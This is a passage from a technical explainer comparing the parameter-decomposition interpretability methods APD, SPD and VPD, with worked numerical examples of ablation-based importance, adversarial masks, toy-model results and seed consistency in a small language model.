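This takes less computation than calculating APD's scores. For the one-layer model with 100 functions, SPD needs four forward passes per input: one with the target model, one with everything masked, and one with each of the two matrices masked separately. It also needs backward passes through the three masked runs to update the weights. APD needs 100 backward passes per input just to calculate its scores.

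### One subcomponent at two levels of importance

Suppose a subcomponent alone supplies an output of 1, and its weights stay fixed while $g$ changes. With a mask of $m$, the squared error is $(1-m)^2$, which averages to $(1-g)^2/3$ over the possible masks. The penalty is $0.003g$, with the coefficient and exponent that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest model. For simplicity, this example omits the one-matrix loss.

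| Predicted importance | Range of masks | Average share removed | Average squared error | Slope of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 40% | 0.213 | −0.530 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 | 2.5% | 0.0008 | −0.030 |

A negative slope means that training raises $g$. When $g$ is 0.2, the runs often remove much of a subcomponent that the output needs, so the prediction is badly wrong and training pushes $g$ up strongly. At 0.95 the push is weak, and $g$ settles at 0.9955. This small shortfall from 1 does little harm because $g$ only sets the lowest permitted mask, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, and nothing makes the subcomponent itself shrink.

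If the subcomponent contributes nothing, the error is always zero and the penalty drives $g$ to 0. For a linear contribution of size $c$, the average error is $c^2(1-g)^2/3$, and $g$ stays above zero only if $c$ exceeds about 0.067. The penalty coefficient therefore largely replaces the $k$ used in APD, but it sets a minimum effect instead of a number of components, so one input can use two subcomponents and another can use twenty.

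### Correcting errors that gradient scores leave in place

SPD still trains with gradients, but it computes them at the masked weights. Part of the network is already missing there, so the gradients carry information about what happens during an ablation.

In the earlier saturated sigmoid example, gradient scores ranked component A, which supplied 8 to the sigmoid, below the much less important component B. Under SPD's losses, with the same penalty as above, A's importance settles at about 0.45 and B's at 0. If A's importance starts at 0.95, the penalty lowers $g$ while the masks stay on the flat part of the sigmoid. Once they reach the steep part, the errors grow and $g$ stops falling. The value 0.45 means that A can lose about half its strength before the output changes enough to outweigh the penalty, so it should not be read as an estimate of A's effect.

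SPD's losses also avoid the error in the two-weight model, where selection by gradient scores wrongly picked A on the input $(0.31,0.2)$ because of a threshold. Removing A changes the output by 0.02, less than the minimum of 0.067 for a nonzero importance, so A's importance falls to 0. Removing B changes the output by 0.2, and B's importance settles at about 0.89.

For the redundant components in $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, gradients and single ablations both gave scores of zero. SPD masks both components together, so the output stays at 1 under every permitted combination of masks only if their importances add up to at least 1. How they share that total depends on the exponent $p$ in the importance penalty. At $p=1$, every split has the same penalty. At $p=2$, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for most of their models, giving each component an importance of 0.5 has half the penalty of keeping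 one and dropping the other. An exponent below 1 favours keeping just one.

Subcomponents with an importance of 0 still learn from the output error, unlike components outside APD's top $k$. The gradient on a subcomponent's weights is proportional to its mask, which averages 0.5 even when $g$ is 0. A subcomponent wrongly given an importance of 0 can therefore still improve.

SPD clips the tiny network's output to between 0 and 1, so the slope is zero outside that range and the prediction could get stuck there. For example, if the raw output is −0.5, a small increase leaves $g$ at 0. SPD therefore uses a slope of 0.01 below 0 in the masked runs, which turns −0.5 into −0.005, and a matching slope above 1 in the penalty.

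### SPD and APD on the same toy models

| Target model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | length ratio 0.893 | length ratio 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | length ratio 0.935 | length ratio 1.010 |
| The same two models with an added identity matrix | failed | length ratios 0.992 and 1.031 |
| 100 functions, one layer | output matrix in about 100 pieces | output matrix as one piece of rank 50 |
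| About 100 functions, three layers | struggled | found the expected pieces |

In all four superposition models, the directions of SPD's subcomponents matched the target columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The five-feature run started with 20 subcomponents. Five each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the results for the two original superposition models held across random seeds and took less tuning than APD's.

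The identity matrix tests whether a method can recognise parts of a model that every input uses. In the five-feature model, one could split the two-dimensional identity matrix into five pieces, one along each feature's direction, each with a strength of 0.4. When only feature 1 is on, its piece passes on 0.4 of the signal and the other four supply the remaining 0.6. Removing any piece would change the output, so all five would need a high importance on every input. Two subcomponents can reproduce the matrix with a smaller penalty, which is what SPD learned.

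The same question applies to the output matrix of the 100-function model. SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, but the output matrix into only 50. Many of these 50 had high importance even when only one feature was on, which is the evidence for treating the matrix as a single shared component. Bushnaq and colleagues think $k$ caused APD's split. This is plausible because a setting that allows about one component per input leaves no room for both a shared component and one for the active function.

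SPD uses no gradient attributions, but it also wrongly split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per feature when the penalty on importance was too high. The team later traced most of this splitting to the slope below 0 in the masked runs, which had allowed slightly negative masks.

In the two-layer model, SPD's subcomponents used the right neurons, but their contributions tended to be slightly larger than the target model's. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why. They also found that results for the two- and three-layer models depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting weights.

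### Too many changes to isolate one cause

| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | gradient attribution | prediction trained on ablations |
| Selection | top $k$ over the batch | a mask for every subcomponent |
| Simplicity | penalty on singular values | no penalty |
| Pieces | may span every matrix, at any rank | rank one, in a single matrix |
| Unselected pieces | removed completely | removed by random amounts |

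Bushnaq and colleagues offer four hypotheses for why SPD is robust: it doesn't require choosing $k$, its gradients reach every subcomponent, it has no simplicity loss, and it doesn't use gradient attributions. They did not run versions of SPD that restore APD's features one at a time.

The papers mostly explain these results by causes other than attributions: the simplicity loss for APD's short columns, $k$ for the split output matrix, and sensitivity to settings for the trouble with deeper models. Rank may also matter, since APD nearly stopped splitting functions in its rank-one run, which still used gradient scores. Attribution errors could still have contributed to the failures on deeper models and on the identity matrix.

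The comparison also omits the most relevant network, the hand-coded gated one where Sharkey had blamed gradient attributions for the difficulties. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless describe SPD's tests as covering all of APD's toy models. The shared models use only ReLUs, so the comparison does not test SPD on saturation errors, where the case against gradients is strongest.

SPD also has settings to tune. The penalty coefficient ranged from 0.003 in the smallest model to 0.000005 in the three-layer model, though these values are not directly comparable because the models and the exponent differed. In 2025 the team described the coefficient as much less sensitive than $k$. A year later, in advice on decomposing language models, Bushnaq and colleagues listed it among the most sensitive settings.

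A cleaner test would keep SPD's rank-one pieces and random masks but calculate each $g$ from gradient attributions. If that version still found the right pieces, the hard cut-off or the simplicity loss would be a more likely cause of APD's fragility. If it failed, that would suggest the learned predictions account for more of SPD's improvement over APD.

### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

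In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues from the AI company Goodfire and the research programme MATS published adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and on average 205 were important at each position in a text.

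VPD addresses a weakness in SPD's random masks. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and half add 0.1 to an output while half subtract 0.1, so they cancel out. Random masks mostly preserve this balance and give an average squared error of 0.08. But removing only the 50 negative subcomponents raises the output by 5, for a squared error of 25. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, so all 100 would keep their importance of 0 during training.

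Random masks also rarely remove nearly all of the unimportant material at once. If 10,000 subcomponents each draw their own $r$, the average draw is almost always within 0.01 of 0.5, so about half of the unimportant material stays in the network on every run.

VPD keeps the random masks and adds a second set. An optimiser searches for the values of $r$ in this second set that do the most damage. It updates these values three times per training step and carries them over from one batch to the next. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions to withstand the resulting ablations.

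The team also trained a version without the adversarial loss, keeping the rest of the configuration the same. The version with the loss predicted text much better under ablation, especially at small values of $r$, where most of each unimportant subcomponent is removed. Without adversarial training, the search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. Learned importance can therefore also be systematically wrong if training never includes the ablations that would expose the error.

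Adversarial training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the finished decomposition's error by the KL divergence between its predictions and the target model's, which is 0 when the two agree exactly. With random masks on a random selection of matrices, it was 0.24. It rose steeply when they gave the adversary more steps to search for damaging masks:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
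|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 words and word fragments in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has found a combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal raises the divergence above that limit.

It is unclear how much of this counts against the decomposition. Networks with features in superposition contain small interference terms that normally cancel, as in the example of the 100 subcomponents, and an unrestricted adversary can always make them add up instead. Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch only flaws that affect many inputs, so in these tests the adversary has to use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch. They don't know how much robustness to demand, but suspect that a better decomposition could be substantially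 more robust.

### Predicting importance in a language model

Each of SPD's tiny networks takes only its own subcomponent's response as input, which is too little information to predict importance in some parts of a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query subcomponent that responds strongly to most forms of the verb "to be". This subcomponent usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", because its effect depends on a matching key earlier in the text. If its response is equally strong in "it is" and "he is", the network must predict the same importance for both. The prediction will be too high in one case or too low in the other, however long training continues.

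VPD instead uses a single transformer that takes the target model's activations from every layer and position as input and predicts all the importances together. The transformer's listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model has. A gradient attribution for a single input is much simpler to compute.

VPD also changes how an importance of 0 can recover. The masked run now uses exactly 0, but the backward pass lets through 1 per cent of the gradient when the gradient would raise the importance. This is a straight-through estimator, a substitute for the true derivative that is also used in networks with quantised activations. Bushnaq and colleagues adopted it because SPD's slightly negative masks had caused instability, and in this case the substitute made training more stable.

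Even a rank-one subcomponent may not be simple. In some VPD decompositions, a single subcomponent seemed to serve two unrelated functions, one when its response was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty on importance alone does not favour splitting these functions between two subcomponents, because two that each matter half as often have the same total importance as one. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of positions at which a subcomponent matters. This expression grows slightly faster than $n$. It is about 25 for one subcomponent that matters at eight positions, but totals about 19 for two that matter at four positions each.

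### Removing everything at once can mislead

A further experiment shows that ablation can produce misleading explanations even when the subcomponents no longer change. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that lead the model to predict "her" after "lost" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". They kept the weights fixed and trained new importance values for this one prediction, using both random and adversarial masks. The training left 150 subcomponents.

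| Network | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Target model | 0.586 |
| 150 subcomponents, all others removed | 1.000 |
| 150 subcomponents, others masked at random | 0.999 |
| 150 subcomponents, others masked adversarially | 0.443 |

The reduced network is more confident than the target model, so it cannot accurately represent how the target model distributes probability across possible words. The search rewarded a high probability for the right word but did not require that probability to match the target model's.

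The problem is worse without adversarial masks. For a prompt that ends with a closing angle bracket, the team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts the bracket when all the others are removed at once. The set they found had only 14 subcomponents and failed completely under adversarial masks. It included some of the main pathways but made the computation look far simpler than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the research that finds circuits by learning which parts to mask probably has the same fault.

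This also applies to APD, because its sparse forward pass completely removes every unselected component too. Even with perfect rankings for that test in place of its gradient scores, APD would not have shown that the unselected components could be removed in other combinations.

### Gradient attributions after training

VPD does not use gradient attributions to choose which subcomponents to train, but its developers use them afterwards to draw graphs of how subcomponents influence one another. For a source $c_1$ and a target $c_2$, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate

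$$\text{attribution}(c_1\to c_2)=\frac{\partial a_{c_2}}{\partial a_{c_1}}\cdot a_{c_1}\cdot g_{c_1}$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's response to its input and $g$ its learned importance. If the source's response is 2, the target's response changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the source, and the source has an importance of 1, the attribution is 1. If the source has an importance of 0, so does the link, however steep the slope. For the graphs of single prompts, the team also blocks the gradient through all other subcomponents, so that the number measures only the direct effect.

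The team warns that a saturated softmax still distorts these estimates. Positive and negative influences can also cancel when the team sums attributions over a whole dataset, so it calculates a second version from absolute values.

An error here can put a misleading link in a graph, but it cannot change the subcomponents, because their training is over. Researchers can also check the links they care about by removing the subcomponents behind them. The strongest positive link to "her" came from an attention subcomponent in the last layer, and removing it changed the model's top prediction to "his". In the bracket example, removing one of the two subcomponents with the strongest links to the output lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. These checks confirm that the high-scoring subcomponents matter,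 but they would not reveal an important link with a low score.

### Building components from gradients

Other researchers base the decomposition itself on gradients. In *Identifying sparsely active circuits through local loss landscape decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) measure the difference between a network's output on an input and a baseline output, and take its gradient with respect to the weights. According to a summary by Bushnaq and colleagues, the method looks for low-rank directions in parameter space that can rebuild these gradients, using only a few for each input.

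In a linear model with two outputs, $f_1=ux_1$ and $f_2=vx_2$, for example, the gradient lies entirely along $u$ when only $x_1$ is on and entirely along $v$ when only $x_2$ is on. Two directions can rebuild every gradient, and one is enough when only one feature is active. The method would therefore recover the two mechanisms without ablating anything.

Two of SPD's authors also worked on this method, so the group objects to how APD used gradients, not to gradients in general. APD's Taylor error came from using gradients to predict the effect of removing whole components. It need not arise when gradients are used only to find which small changes to the weights affect which inputs.

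Saturation could still hide a mechanism, because a weight that feeds a saturated sigmoid has almost no gradient for the directions to reconstruct. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that SPD differs by checking the effect of ablations directly instead of relying on a local approximation. Matena and Raffel's *Uncovering model processing strategies with non-negative per-example Fisher factorization* (2025) takes a related local approach, decomposing matrices that measure how sensitive a model's predictions on each input are to small changes in its weights.

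### Different results from different seeds

Repeated runs of VPD find subcomponents that agree far more than chance would produce but are still far from identical, which suggests that ablation does not identify a single correct set. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the vectors $U_c$, 0.52 for $V_c$, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, which match only if both vectors do. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 respectively.

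Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from the target model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they are unsure how much agreement between seeds matters. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider and more sparsely active one. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations agreed much better across seeds, averaging 0.61 and 0.81 for two types. Those trained on the final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.35 and 0.44.

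The number of subcomponents in use is more stable. When the team varied the number available from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the capacity they had. VPD therefore does not seem to produce ever narrower subcomponents when more are available, although a stable count does not show that the subcomponents are the right ones.

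The language model's second layer may have decomposed badly. Only 848 of its subcomponents stayed in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers, and those in its MLP interacted unusually often. The team calls this part of the decomposition "somewhat pathological".

Researchers outside the core team have also tried SPD. In *Decomposition of small transformer models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small and to a toy transformer, where they found induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this work as evidence that parameter decomposition can handle attention, but note that no one applying SPD had yet measured how well the results hold up under adversarial ablation.
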